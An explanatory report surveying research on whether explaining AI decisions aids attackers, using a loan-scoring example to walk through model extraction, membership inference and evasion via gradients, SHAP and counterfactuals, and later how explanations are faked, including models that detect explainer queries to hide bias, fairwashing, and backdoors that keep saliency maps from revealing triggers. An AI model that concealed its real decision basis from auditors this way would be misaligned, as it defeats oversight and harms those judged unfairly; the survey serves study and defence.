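# Whether explaining AI systems weakens their security, disrupts their use or distracts from testing them

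## What do explanation, robustness, seamless design and testing mean here?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research into how to tell people why an AI system gave a particular output. Suppose a bank decides on loans using a model fitted to the records of past borrowers, and it refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 a year. The bank could also give a reason by telling the applicant that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000, which is the example used in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017).

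Even in such a simple case, there are three objections to adding the reason. People could exploit it. Applicants might learn which figures to manipulate, and a competitor might learn how the bank scores its customers; Wachter and colleagues list both worries among the interests that firms have in secrecy. The reason could also clutter the service, since an applicant on a phone wants a decision in seconds and a loan officer has other applications to review. And it could be less valuable than proof that the model predicts well. On this view, the bank has shown what matters if it can show that its model reliably separates people who repay from people who don't, and the effort of explaining single decisions would have been more useful in further testing.

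### What counts as an explanation

Researchers have no agreed definition of explainability or its near-synonym, interpretability. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reviewed the literature and found papers that called their models interpretable without defining the term. The papers' reasons for wanting interpretability (trust, fairness, clues about causes) were not always compatible. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that no all-purpose definition is possible, because what makes a model understandable varies by domain.

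In this report, an explanation is information about why a system gave an output, beyond the output itself. This broad definition is enough to state the three objections. It includes the sentence about the £45,000 income, from which the applicant learns how the decision depends on a fact about her but nothing about the model's internal workings.

An inherently interpretable model, such as a short list of if-then rules, needs no separate explanation because it is simple enough for people to follow its actual computation. Rudin gives the example of a three-rule model that uses only age and number of past crimes to predict whether someone will be arrested again. She reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool in American courts that uses more than 130 factors. Models of the same type can differ in how interpretable they are. Lipton points out that a very long rule list or a linear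 model with thousands of inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

When people cannot follow a model directly, they can use a post hoc explanation, computed after the fact. This explanation usually approximates the model, so it can be wrong. Rudin argues that it must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model. An explanation can also predict the same outputs as the model from different inputs. Her example is a model that uses age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data she discusses. A second model built to mimic it might use race instead and match its predictions quite accurately, but it would give defendants a false account of their scores. She prefers to call such approximations "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

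### How four common methods work

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a model's output without looking inside the model. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, such as by deleting words from a text, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a small linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The few weights in that linear model are the explanation. In one example from the paper, a model predicts flu, and the explanation shows that "sneeze" and "headache" count towards the prediction while "no fatigue" counts against it.

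*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which assigns each feature a share of the difference between the model's prediction for a case and its average prediction. The method adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected prediction, and averages those changes over every possible order, because in most models the order affects the result. For a linear model with independent features, each feature's share is its weight times its value minus the average value. If each £1,000 of income adds two points to a credit score and applicants earn £40,000 on average, an applicant who earns £30,000 gets minus 20 points for income.

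Gradient saliency maps are used with image classifiers, such as a model that reads scans. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) take the derivative of a class's score with respect to every pixel and display the sizes of the derivatives as a picture. Computing the whole map takes a single backward pass through the network. Bright spots mark the pixels where a small change would affect the score most, but the map doesn't show what the network does with those pixels. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog whose maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

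All three methods are feature attributions: they give each input feature a score for its influence on the output. A counterfactual explanation is a different sort of object, a nearby input that would have received a different decision. To find one, Wachter and colleagues hold the model f fixed and look for the input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, y′ is the output the person wants, d measures how far x′ is from x, and λ is a weight that they raise until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The choice of d matters a good deal. In a test on law-school records, they first used plain squared distance with no limits on the values, and for one student the search changed the race variable from 0 to a meaningless 0.3. They prefer a distance that adds up the changes in all features, each divided by that feature's typical spread, because it tends to produce answers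 that change only a few features.

The reasoning trace of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is another possible form of explanation. It is the text the model writes while working towards its answer. It reads like an explanation, but only experiments can show how far it reflects what produced the answer.

### Adversarial examples and robustness

The search for a counterfactual has a hostile twin. Wachter and colleagues note that computer scientists were already looking for the smallest change to an image that flips a classifier's output, and were doing it to show how easily the classifier fails. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and on purpose so that the model errs. Formally, take an input x with true label y, and a limit ε on how large a change counts as slight. An adversarial example is an x′ for which

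d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls this the untargeted case. In the targeted case, the attacker wants one particular wrong label. For a lender with only two possible answers, the two cases are the same.

The definition assumes that y is still the right label for x′. That is safe when someone changes a photograph's pixels too slightly to see, but less safe with loans. An applicant whose income really rises to £45,000 may have become a better risk, in which case approving her is correct. The same calculation can therefore produce useful advice or an attack, depending on whether the correct label changes with the input.

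Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model's outputs stay correct when an attacker chooses the inputs within stated limits. Average accuracy does not measure this, because it is the share of test cases x for which the model's output f(x) equals the correct answer y, and those cases were not chosen to cause errors. Robust accuracy is the share of test cases for which f(x′) = y at every input x′ within a distance ε of x. A model can get 95% of a test set right even if, very close to each of those cases, there is another input it gets wrong. A random sample almost never includes these inputs, but an attacker searches for them.

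Even models trained to resist attack lose much of their accuracy when attacked. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the published results of 98 such models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. On average, the models classify 87.49% of unaltered images correctly, but this falls to 53.44% when a standard set of attacks can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. The most robust model scores 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.28% under attack. The scores under attack may overstate robustness, since a stronger attack might find errors that the standard set misses.

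Defended models also tend to be less accurate on unaltered images. For 41 of the 98, Bunzel found an accuracy figure for exactly the same architecture without the defence, and the defended versions were on average 7.92 points less accurate. A buyer who ranked models by accuracy alone would often pick the undefended one.

A robustness figure holds only under the limits set for the attack. A different set of 20 models averages 76.36% under a weaker kind of attack on the same photographs. Security researchers therefore begin with a threat model, which normally states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). The security objection to explanation is that it may add to the attacker's knowledge.

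### What attackers want

In evasion, the attacker presents an adversarial example to get a wrong output. An applicant attempts this when she raises her declared income just enough to cross the bank's threshold, though her finances haven't changed. In model extraction, the attacker sends the model many queries and builds a working copy from the answers, which might save a rival lender the cost of developing its own. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training set. If a bank trained a model only on customers who had defaulted, learning that someone's record was in the set would reveal that they had defaulted.

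*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks written for the American standards agency NIST, classes evasion as a violation of integrity, and extraction and membership inference as compromises of privacy. It uses "robustness" more broadly, to mean a system's ability to withstand any of these attacks. It does not cover inaccuracy that involves no attacker.

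That catalogue has no separate entry for gaming, although it is the worry lenders know best. Gaming means changing what a system measures about you to get a better decision, without changing what the system is meant to assess. Lipton gives the example of American credit scores. A borrower can periodically request a higher credit limit while keeping their spending the same. This lowers the ratio of debt to available credit and raises the score, but doesn't change the borrower's ability to repay. Gaming differs from inflating one's income on an application because every figure in the file is true. The boundary between gaming and evasion is still not sharp, because a small change that flips the decision without affecting the person's real creditworthiness also fits the formal definition of an adversarial example.

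### Who receives the explanation

How much an explanation reveals depends on who sees it, and people want explanations for different purposes. A developer at the bank uses one to find faults in the model. An auditor, inside the bank or at a regulator, wants to know whether the model treats people lawfully, but a single explanation is weak evidence of that. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual which leaves race unchanged does not show that race played no part, and they expect large-scale statistical analysis to be better for finding systematic bias.

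The operator, here the loan officer, works with the output and has to combine it with information the model was not given. Rudin describes the same problem in court, where some judges may not know that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. A transparent model would let them see the omission. The affected person is the applicant. Wachter and colleagues say an explanation could help her understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and tell her what to change before she applies again. The public has an interest in whether banks should be using such models at all, and anything a bank publishes to inform that question also reaches fraudsters.

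One format of explanation will rarely suit all of these people. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, a specialist may be able to read a small Bayesian network, but a lay reader may find a few weighted factors easier to understand.

### Seamless design and performance testing

Seamless design hides a system's workings and limits so that use is uninterrupted, as in the loan app that shows only a decision. Seamful design deliberately shows some of those workings and limits where users can act on them. For example, the app could tell the loan officer that the model's training data included few self-employed applicants while she can still ask for more documents. Explanations can also interrupt use by making people wait. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a model made of 1,000 decision trees, but about ten minutes for one prediction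 of a large image classifier.

Performance testing means judging a system by its measured results on trials, test sets or deployment data, without considering how it works. The usual measures need only the predictions and the true answers, as Lipton notes, so anyone who has both can score any model, however opaque. The standard worry is that a model can score well by using a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the available data but fails elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate with the diagnosis. A model that relied on the number would do well on test data from the same source but badly on new patients.

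### Three separate disputes

Someone can accept any one of the three objections and reject the other two. If a bank gave explanations only to its own developers, fraudsters would learn nothing and applicants would see no extra screen, but the engineers' months might have been better spent on a larger trial. If the bank instead published its scoring factors in a document separate from the application, this would interrupt no one and take little work, but it may still help people game the score. A vague line about affordability on the decision screen would take an afternoon to add and probably reveal almost nothing, but applicants would have one more thing to read.

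## What can an attacker learn from an explanation?

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a simple formula:

score = 0.5 × income + 0.3 × years employed − 0.4 × debts

Income and debts are in tens of thousands of pounds, and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 2.0. An applicant with an income of 4, one year in her job and debts of 1.5 scores 2.0 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 1.7, so the bank refuses her. She knows the pass mark, the three inputs and that the score is a weighted sum, but not the weights.

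If the bank sends her the score with a gradient explanation (the derivative of the score with respect to each input), she receives 1.7 and the numbers 0.5, 0.3 and −0.4. In a weighted sum, the derivatives are the weights. When she multiplies them by her own figures and adds the results, she gets exactly 1.7, so the formula has no added constant and she has learned the whole model from one query.

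If she sees only scores, she needs four queries to find the three weights and any constant. Her real figures return a score of 1.7. Adding one unit of income raises it to 2.2, so the weight on income is 0.5. Adding a year of employment instead returns 2.0, and adding a unit of debt returns 1.3, so those weights are 0.3 and −0.4. She then finds the constant by multiplying her real figures by their weights and subtracting the total from 1.7.

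If the bank answers only yes or no, she has to search for the boundary. The bank refuses her at an income of 4 and would approve her at 5, so she tries 4.5 (refused), then 4.75 (approved), and keeps halving the gap. After ten halvings, she knows the boundary is at 4.6, to within about a thousandth. Two more searches show that she would also pass with two years in her job or with debts of 0.75. These three values are 0.6, 1 and 0.75 away from her real figures, and the size of each weight is inversely proportional to its distance. About thirty answers give her the ratios between the weights. With those and one point on the boundary, she can predict every decision, though not the scores.

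A counterfactual can reveal as much as all thirty answers or much less, depending on how the bank measures distance. If it uses straight-line distance, the nearest approved applicant has an income of 4.3, 1.18 years of employment and debts of 1.26. Those changes (0.3, 0.18 and −0.24) are in the same ratio as the weights, so a single counterfactual reveals the decision rule. Wachter and colleagues prefer a distance measure that tends to give counterfactuals with few changed features. With that measure, the bank might only tell her that an income of 4.6 would have been enough, which saves her one of the three searches.

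Once she has the weights, she can work out how little she needs to lie. If she misstates each figure by 0.25 in the direction that helps her, her score rises by 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4) = 0.3, which is just enough for approval. If she changed income alone, she would have to overstate it by 0.6.

The harm from the gradient explanation depends on what the bank already reveals. The explanation saves the applicant about thirty queries if the bank gives only yes-or-no answers, and three if it gives scores. If the bank publishes its formula, she learns nothing new from the explanation.

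### What the explanation adds

The current assessment of such attacks comes from Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a preprint review of 25 studies that used explanations to copy models or to extract private data. They define marginal leakage as the attacker's success with the explanation minus the same attacker's success without it:

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

M measures the success of the attack A, for example by how often a copied model agrees with the original. Both terms include the model's output o, the attacker's background knowledge K and the number of queries Q, and they differ only in whether they include the explanation e. In the loan example, the gradient has high marginal leakage for an attacker who can send only one query, but none for an attacker who can collect four scores, because she would recover the formula without the gradient.

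Many of the 25 studies changed something else along with the explanation, such as the way the attacker chose queries or trained the copy. A high success rate in one of these studies shows that the attack works, but not how much safer the service would have been without explanations.

Oksuz and colleagues also distinguish five routes by which an attacker obtains an explanation. The most direct is to query the service and receive one, as the loan applicant did. An attacker can also derive an explanation from the model's predictions. LIME needs only the model's outputs on altered inputs, so if a bank removes its explanation page but still returns scores, attackers can still run LIME. In secondary disclosure, the attacker obtains an explanation that the service made for someone else, perhaps because the customer shared it or a thief copied it from storage. Some attacks require privileged access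 to the model or its training process, which a developer or auditor might have. Finally, a company may release a simplified model that approximates the whole original, and anyone with a copy can study it indefinitely without querying the company's service.

These routes matter because many security papers call an attack "black-box" whenever the attacker can't see the model's parameters. The loan applicant couldn't see the parameters either, but she learned them from the gradient.

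### Copying a model

In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) tried the gradient attack on image classifiers they had trained themselves. They trained each copy to match the original's outputs on the queried images and, in one condition, its gradients too. One original was a one-layer classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), which works much like the loan score but has 784 inputs. The attack needed one gradient query to identify this model, compared with 784 ordinary queries. A copy of a small convolutional network for the same digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without.

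The advantage was smaller for larger models. Milli and colleagues trained two deeper networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. For these, gradients reduced the queries needed to reach 75% accuracy only about tenfold. Gradients helped very little when the attacker didn't know the architecture and tried to copy VGG11 with a ResNet-18.

They also proved a theorem about networks with one hidden layer, of the form

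f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ max(Aᵢ·x, 0)

where the sum runs over h hidden units. Each unit is either off and adds nothing, or on and adds a weighted sum of the inputs. As long as the same units stay on, the whole network is a weighted sum and its gradient is constant. The attacker moves along a straight line through the space of inputs and uses repeated halving to find the points where the gradient jumps. Each jump equals the weights of the unit that has just switched, except that the sign may be wrong, and a set of linear equations then settles the signs.

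With high probability, this method recovers an exactly equivalent function in O(h log h) queries, where h is the number of hidden units. The number of queries grows only a little faster than h and doesn't depend on the number of inputs, d. Without gradients, the attacker needs on the order of d × h queries. The proof requires the units' weight vectors to be linearly independent, so it doesn't apply to networks with more hidden units than inputs. It also doesn't cover deeper networks.

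In those experiments the attacker mostly had suitable images to send. In *MEGEX*, Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara (2021) studied an attacker who has none and trains a second network to generate inputs on which the copy and the original give different outputs. Training that network requires the original's gradient, which earlier attackers had estimated by sending extra, slightly altered inputs. A gradient explanation provides it exactly. After 20 million queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.5% accurate, the copy made with explanations was 92.3% accurate, compared with 80.6% for the copy made without them.

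The true gap is probably smaller, because the inventors of the explanation-free method had reported 88.1% with the same number of queries, which would reduce the advantage from 11.7 points to 4.2. On a dataset of house numbers, explanations made no difference to the final accuracy. Oksuz and colleagues describe a 2024 version of the work in which the explanation-free copy reached about 81% after 20 million queries and the attack with explanations reached the same level after 2.5 million. They comment that even 2.5 million queries is a large number, so the result doesn't show that every service offering gradient explanations can be copied with few queries.

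A 2022 study by Yan and colleagues provides some of the cleaner evidence on how much explanations leak beyond what predictions already reveal. Oksuz and colleagues report that the study trained copies of a model on predictions alone and on predictions plus feature attributions, using the same experimental design for both. The attributions improved the copy's accuracy by 1.25 points on handwritten digits and 9.25 points on CIFAR-10.

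A bank is much more likely to send an applicant a counterfactual than a gradient. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, trained a neural network on Adult, a set of records from the 1994 American census, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The attacker sent 1,000 records, received a decision and one counterfactual for each, and trained a copy on both. The copy matched the original on 94 to 95% of test cases if she drew her records from the same population as the training data, about 93% if she knew only how each feature was distributed on its own, and 84 to 86% if she made up records at random. A copy trained on 8,059 decisions without counterfactuals matched the original on 81%.

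I̶t would be a mistake to credit the whole difference to knowledge of the boundary.

Each counterfactual has the opposite decision from the record it explains, so an attacker who trains on both gets equal numbers of each decision. Ordinary queries can return mostly the more common decision, but an attacker could correct some of that imbalance without explanations. The results without counterfactuals also depended on the copy's architecture. On records of Florida offenders, the copy agreed with the original on 71% of cases when it shared the original's architecture and on 85% when the attacker tried several others. Copies made with counterfactuals still did better on those records, at 92 to 94% after 1,000 queries, but comparing them with the 71% figure overstates how much counterfactuals help a competent attacker.

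*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) showed how an attacker can make an exact copy of a decision tree, or of a random forest, which combines many trees. A tree splits its inputs at thresholds, such as an income above or below £30,000, which divides the space of possible inputs into boxes. The attacker starts at the centre of the space and asks for a counterfactual, the nearest input that gets a different decision. If the two inputs differ in some feature, the tree must have a threshold at the counterfactual's value, so the attacker cuts the space in two there and repeats the process inside each piece. In the paper's illustration, both features run from 0 to 1. The attacker asks about (0.5, 0.5), receives (0.5, 0.4), and learns that the second feature has a threshold at 0.4. When a piece contains no counterfactual, every input in it gets the same decision, and the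 attacker moves on. Once no pieces are left, the copy gives the same decision as the original for every input.

This guarantee holds only if the service returns the exact nearest counterfactual and searches only within the region that the attacker names, which would be unusual. In the worst case, copying a tree with n thresholds spread over p features takes on the order of (n/p)ᵖ queries, or 100,000 for 50 thresholds over five features. But Khouna and colleagues' attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding, an earlier method of copying trees, in many of the settings they tested, according to Oksuz and colleagues.

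Feature attributions such as LIME and SHAP can help an attacker choose which queries to send next. Oksuz and colleagues describe their own earlier attack that used attributions this way. It copied a simple breast-cancer model closely with 100 queries but failed on images, where attributions for single pixels gave it too little information. They decline to rank explanation methods by risk. Studies also differ in what they count as one query, since a service may evaluate its model many times to produce one SHAP explanation.

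### Finding out who was in the training data

The loan formula has the same gradient for every applicant. That makes it very easy to copy, but an attacker can't use the gradient to work out whose records the bank used to build the formula. That attack, called membership inference, only works if explanations differ between people who were in the training data and people who weren't.

In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) found such a difference in an explanation's variance, which is how widely its feature scores are spread. Training tends to push the training records away from the model's decision boundary, to where the model is confident and small changes to a feature barely affect its output, so the scores are all small. Records from outside the training set lie closer to the boundary on average, where the scores are larger and more uneven. The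 attacker therefore sets a variance threshold and guesses that any record whose explanation falls below it was in the training data. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) refines this attack by comparing how likely the observed variance would be for a member and for a non-member. Unlike attacks based on the model's error, neither version requires the attacker to know the correct label.

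In experiments on synthetic data, Shokri and colleagues found no correlation between variance and membership when the records had few features. They also found that SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, resisted membership inference better than raw gradients but gave somewhat worse explanations. Milli and colleagues had found that the same averaging made practically no difference to how quickly an attacker could copy a model. A bank that chose SmoothGrad to protect its customers' privacy might therefore do little to stop an attacker from copying its model.

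Counterfactuals measure distance from the boundary more directly. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2023) used the distance between a record and its counterfactual to infer whether the record was in the training data, and Oksuz and colleagues report that the results varied. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5. On HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset, one method of generating counterfactuals gave an AUC of 0.679. Several settings on Adult and on a diabetes dataset stayed close to 0.5.

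Even with an AUC of only 0.679, an attack can pose a serious risk to a few people. When Pawelczyk and colleagues set the HELOC attack to wrongly flag only 1% of non-members, it correctly identified 5.13% of members and missed the rest. If members and non-members were equally common, about five in six of the people it flagged would be members.

Liu and colleagues (2024) reported much higher figures with a different method. They used seven kinds of feature attribution to rank an image's pixels, altered the most or least important regions step by step, and recorded how the model's confidence changed. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, AUC was between about 0.915 and 0.931. But a version that chose the regions without any explanation also did substantially better than older attacks. Much of the improvement came from sending many altered images, which an attacker can do whether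 or not the service provides explanations.

Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, attacked 15 explanation methods on image benchmarks and found up to 74.9% more membership leakage than Liu and colleagues had. Their attack used only the explanation, without the predicted label or confidence score, so it is better evidence that explanations themselves reveal membership, although an attacker on a real service would usually have the prediction too. The researchers traced the leakage to properties such as how sparse an explanation is and how sharply it responds to small changes in the input. The risk can therefore differ between methods in the same family and between settings of a single method.

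### Changing the input to change the answer

The applicant who misstated each figure by 0.25 used an explanation for evasion. She learned little from it about which way to change each figure, because anyone can guess that a higher income helps and more debt hurts. But a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and nobody can guess which to raise and which to lower. A gradient gives the direction for each one. Tiny changes in those directions add up, just as her three changes of 0.25 added up to 0.3.

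Vu, Lai and Nguyen (2024), in *XSUB*, used feature attributions to change a few pixels by a large amount. The attacker finds the pixels that count most towards the correct label and replaces them with the most influential pixels from an image of another class. Since she can choose that image in advance, the number of queries per attack stays constant. Vu and colleagues report that replacing one pixel was sometimes enough to change the model's prediction. The attacker can also replace more pixels or exaggerate the new values, but a person is then more likely to notice.

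An earlier method, EG-Booster, starts from an ordinary adversarial example and uses attributions to keep the changes that affect the output and drop the rest. According to Vu and colleagues, it was highly effective when the attacker had full access to the model, but it fooled the model only 28.87% of the time when the attacker could only query it. Attributions clearly help someone who is already attacking a model, but how much they add for an outsider is less certain. Oksuz and colleagues left evasion out of their review.

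Gaming requires far less information than any of these attacks. Suppose the bank tells our applicant that it would have approved her with debts of 0.75. She borrows from her brother, pays off half the debts on her credit file, applies again, and repays him later. She needed one explanation and no knowledge of the weights, so a limit on queries would not have stopped her.

The danger depends on which feature the explanation names. If the bank had told her that two years in her job would have been enough, she could only have waited or lied. If many applicants learn the same trick, low debts stop being a good sign that someone will repay, and the model becomes less accurate for everyone. Milli and colleagues list this loss of accuracy among the valid reasons for a company to keep its model secret.

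### Attacks on commercial services

Most of these experiments took place in laboratories. Milli and colleagues described the explanation service in their attack as hypothetical. Aïvodji and colleagues built their own target models from public data, as did Miura and colleagues. Ben Hmida and colleagues worked with image benchmarks. Copying a model through its predictions alone has a longer practical record, and Milli and colleagues credit Tramèr and others with demonstrating this in 2016.

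In the clearest test of an explanation attack on commercial services, Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), whose work Oksuz and colleagues summarise, tried to recover a customer's private inputs from their SHAP explanation. They tested the attack on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attacker first sends her own inputs to learn how explanations relate to them, then uses that relationship to infer another customer's inputs from their explanation.

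The loan formula shows why this is possible. If the average income is 3, our applicant's SHAP share for income is 0.5 × (4 − 3) = 0.5. Someone who knows the weight and the average can divide the share by the weight and add the average to get her income of 4, even if the explanation never states it. Toma and Kikuchi (2024) proved that exact recovery is possible for linear regression when the SHAP values are exact. Commercial services usually return approximations, and Luo and colleagues recovered the more important features more reliably than the less important ones.

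This attack works on people whose records were never in the training data, so methods that protect training records don't prevent it. However, the attacker must first obtain the other customer's explanation. Luo and colleagues assumed the attacker already had it when they demonstrated the reconstruction on commercial services.

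## Can an explanation be falsified?

The applicant was able to copy the bank's formula from a gradient only because the gradient was correct. A system that explains its decisions outputs both a decision and an explanation, and a separate program often computes the explanation after the model has made the decision. The bank can change the explanation without changing the decision, and an outsider may be able to do so too.

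Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*, classify these attacks by their goal. A prediction-preserving attack changes only the explanation, so a correct diagnosis might come with a misleading picture. An explanation-preserving attack changes the prediction but hides the tampering by keeping the explanation an untouched input would have received. A dual attack changes both. The attacker may tamper with the input, the model, or the whole system, including the code that reports explanations. The owner can alter all of these, but customers can usually alter only their own inputs.

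### Redrawing a saliency map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, call an interpretation fragile if two images that look the same and get the same label can get substantially different explanations. They worried, for example, that a network might correctly label two such versions of a scan as malignant, but a doctor who used the saliency map to decide where to take a biopsy could choose the wrong place.

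Their attack starts from the original image. For each pixel, the attacker calculates whether raising or lowering its value would change the map more, then moves every pixel slightly in that direction. She repeats this many times, keeping each pixel within a small distance ε of its original value and making sure the label doesn't change. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, a survey of more than 50 papers, write the result as

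f(x′) ≈ f(x) and g(f, x′) ≠ g(f, x)

where g is the explanation method. An ordinary adversarial example pushes the image across the model's decision boundary. As *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes it, this attack moves the image along the boundary's contour instead, so the label stays the same. Ghorbani and colleagues show examples for three gradient-based methods in which the highlighted area moves to parts of the image that a person would consider irrelevant.

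Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can even choose which saliency map an altered image produces. In one example, they changed a photograph imperceptibly so that its map displayed the words "this explanation was manipulated". They traced the problem to the curvature of the model.

A fraud detector with two inputs shows why curvature matters. Let a be how far a payment's amount is from the customer's habits and b how far its time of day is, and let the score be √(a² + b²). A payment with a = 0.1 and b = 0 scores 0.1, and its gradient is (1, 0), so the explanation is entirely about the amount. Moving the payment a distance of only 0.14, to a = 0 and b = 0.1, leaves the score at 0.1 but changes the gradient to (0, 1), so the explanation is entirely about the time. For a payment that scores 10, the same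 change in explanation would require a move of 14, because the curve of equal scores has a hundredth of the curvature there.

Dombrowski and colleagues used this to derive a limit on the attack. A gradient can't change by more than the curvature (the size of the model's second derivatives) added up along the path between the two inputs. In the example, the curvature is 10 and the path along the curve is 0.157 long, so the limit is 1.57, and the gradient changed by 1.41. Many image networks are built from units that switch on and off, which puts sharp kinks in the model's surface where the gradient jumps.

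The gradient is still correct for the altered input, but it misleads the doctor because she believes it explains an unaltered scan.

### Newer results on images and security alerts

Both of these attacks need the model's internals, but the attack in *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) needs only its predictions and explanations. The attack finds the model's second most likely class for an image, then takes a second image that the model confidently puts in that class. It uses the explanation for the second image to identify that image's most influential pixel values, and blends a little of them into the first image in a single step.

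A 3% blend of the top fifth of those values changed the SHAP-style explanations of a vision transformer by 88.6% on average, measured as the total difference between the original and new maps divided by the total of the original. The model's confidence in its original answer moved by only 1.44 points. Random noise at the same settings changed the explanations by 41.1%. On an older network, ResNet-18, the attack changed the explanations by 49.0% and noise by 41.9%. When the researchers altered only the top twentieth, noise changed them slightly more than the attack did (29.1% against 27.2%). Much of the instability in ResNet-18's explanations can therefore occur without an attacker. Pesce and colleagues also used a similarity formula, rather than human viewers, to judge whether the changes were visible.

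Explanations of security alerts can shift too. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) attacked random forests and XGBoost, another method that combines many decision trees, on four cybersecurity datasets. On a set of phishing web addresses, one attack on XGBoost's predictions barely reduced accuracy, which averaged 98.0% across attack strengths, compared with 98.1% without an attack. But the SHAP values still shifted, which could lead an analyst to investigate the wrong feature of a correctly flagged address.

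Their stability index, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.111 for XGBoost and 0.287 for the random forest. A score of 0.111 means that the shift in SHAP values, averaged over all attack strengths, was about 89% of the shift at full strength. The index measures how early the explanations move as the attack gets stronger, but not how far they move. Under a stronger attack on one dataset of encrypted traffic, XGBoost had the better index although its SHAP values had moved about ten times as far as the random forest's. That tenfold figure is rough because the two models' SHAP values are in different units. The ranking of the models also varied between random seeds on three of the four datasets.

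Rajhans and Khawarey altered each feature independently, so some of their inputs may describe network traffic that couldn't exist. On the other hand, none of their attacks was designed to distort explanations, and an attack that was might change them more.

### A model that recognises the explainer

Some of the altered copies that LIME makes of a loan application will describe people who are unlikely to exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in her job. To measure a feature's effect before adding the others, SHAP commonly fills the gaps with values from other people's records, which can produce equally odd combinations.

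Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a model that exploits this. The owner begins with a biased model f, which makes the decisions she wants, and an innocent model ψ, which uses something harmless. She generates altered copies of real records in the way LIME or SHAP would, and trains a detector to distinguish them from the originals. She then deploys the combination:

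e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) if x looks artificial

Real applicants get the biased decision. When LIME explains one of those decisions, nearly all its queries go to the unbiased model, so the explanation describes that model.

The researchers tested this on records of defendants scored by COMPAS, the tool used in American courts. Their biased model used only race to decide who was high risk, and their innocent model used invented features unrelated to race. Explanations of the biased model on its own showed its reliance on race. LIME and SHAP explanations of the combined model tended to rank an invented feature above race, although race still determined the decisions about real defendants. Baniecki and Biecek show the same effect with a model that predicts violent crime in American communities. The model relied on the percentage of white residents, but the SHAP explanation gave more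 weight to one or two unrelated features.

The trick fails if the detector can't recognise the altered copies that the explainer sends to the model. Several defences therefore make these copies more realistic, and one discards copies that look abnormal before calculating the explanation. In the crime example, discarding them put the percentage of white residents back at the top of the explanation. But in 2023 Baniecki and Biecek knew of no research on attackers who adapt to such defences.

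A model can also have a backdoor, meaning that it behaves normally until it sees a secret trigger, such as a sticker in a photograph. Some security tools look for backdoors by checking whether a saliency map highlights a suspicious patch. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026) describes backdoors that control the explanation as well as the prediction, so that the map no longer points to the trigger. A company that downloads a model from a stranger could therefore get false reassurance from its own explanation software.

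### Making a biased model look fair

A bank that controls the whole system can falsify explanations without a detector. It can train several simple, fair-looking models and, for each decision, report an explanation from one that gives the same answer as the biased model. Researchers call this fairwashing. The biased model still makes every decision, so its accuracy doesn't change.

An applicant could try to catch the bank in a deception by requesting many explanations and looking for contradictions. Merrer and Trédan studied this kind of deception by a remote service, and Baniecki and Biecek report that detecting it took an impractically large number of queries. Explanations can also mislead people while closely matching a model's outputs. In a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani, such explanations considerably affected people's judgement of the model. People trusted it less when the explanation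 included race or gender, and more when it included features relevant to the task.

The owner can also build the deception into the model's formula. Suppose that in one town everyone from an ethnic minority lives in a single postcode and nobody else does. Let m be 1 for members of the minority and p be 1 for residents of that postcode, so m = p for every real applicant. The bank scores people by income − 2m. For any number k, it could instead use

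score = income − km + (k − 2)p

and every real applicant would get the same score as before. If the bank sets k to 0, the gradient for ethnicity is 0 and the gradient for postcode is −2. An explanation would report, correctly, that the formula doesn't use ethnicity.

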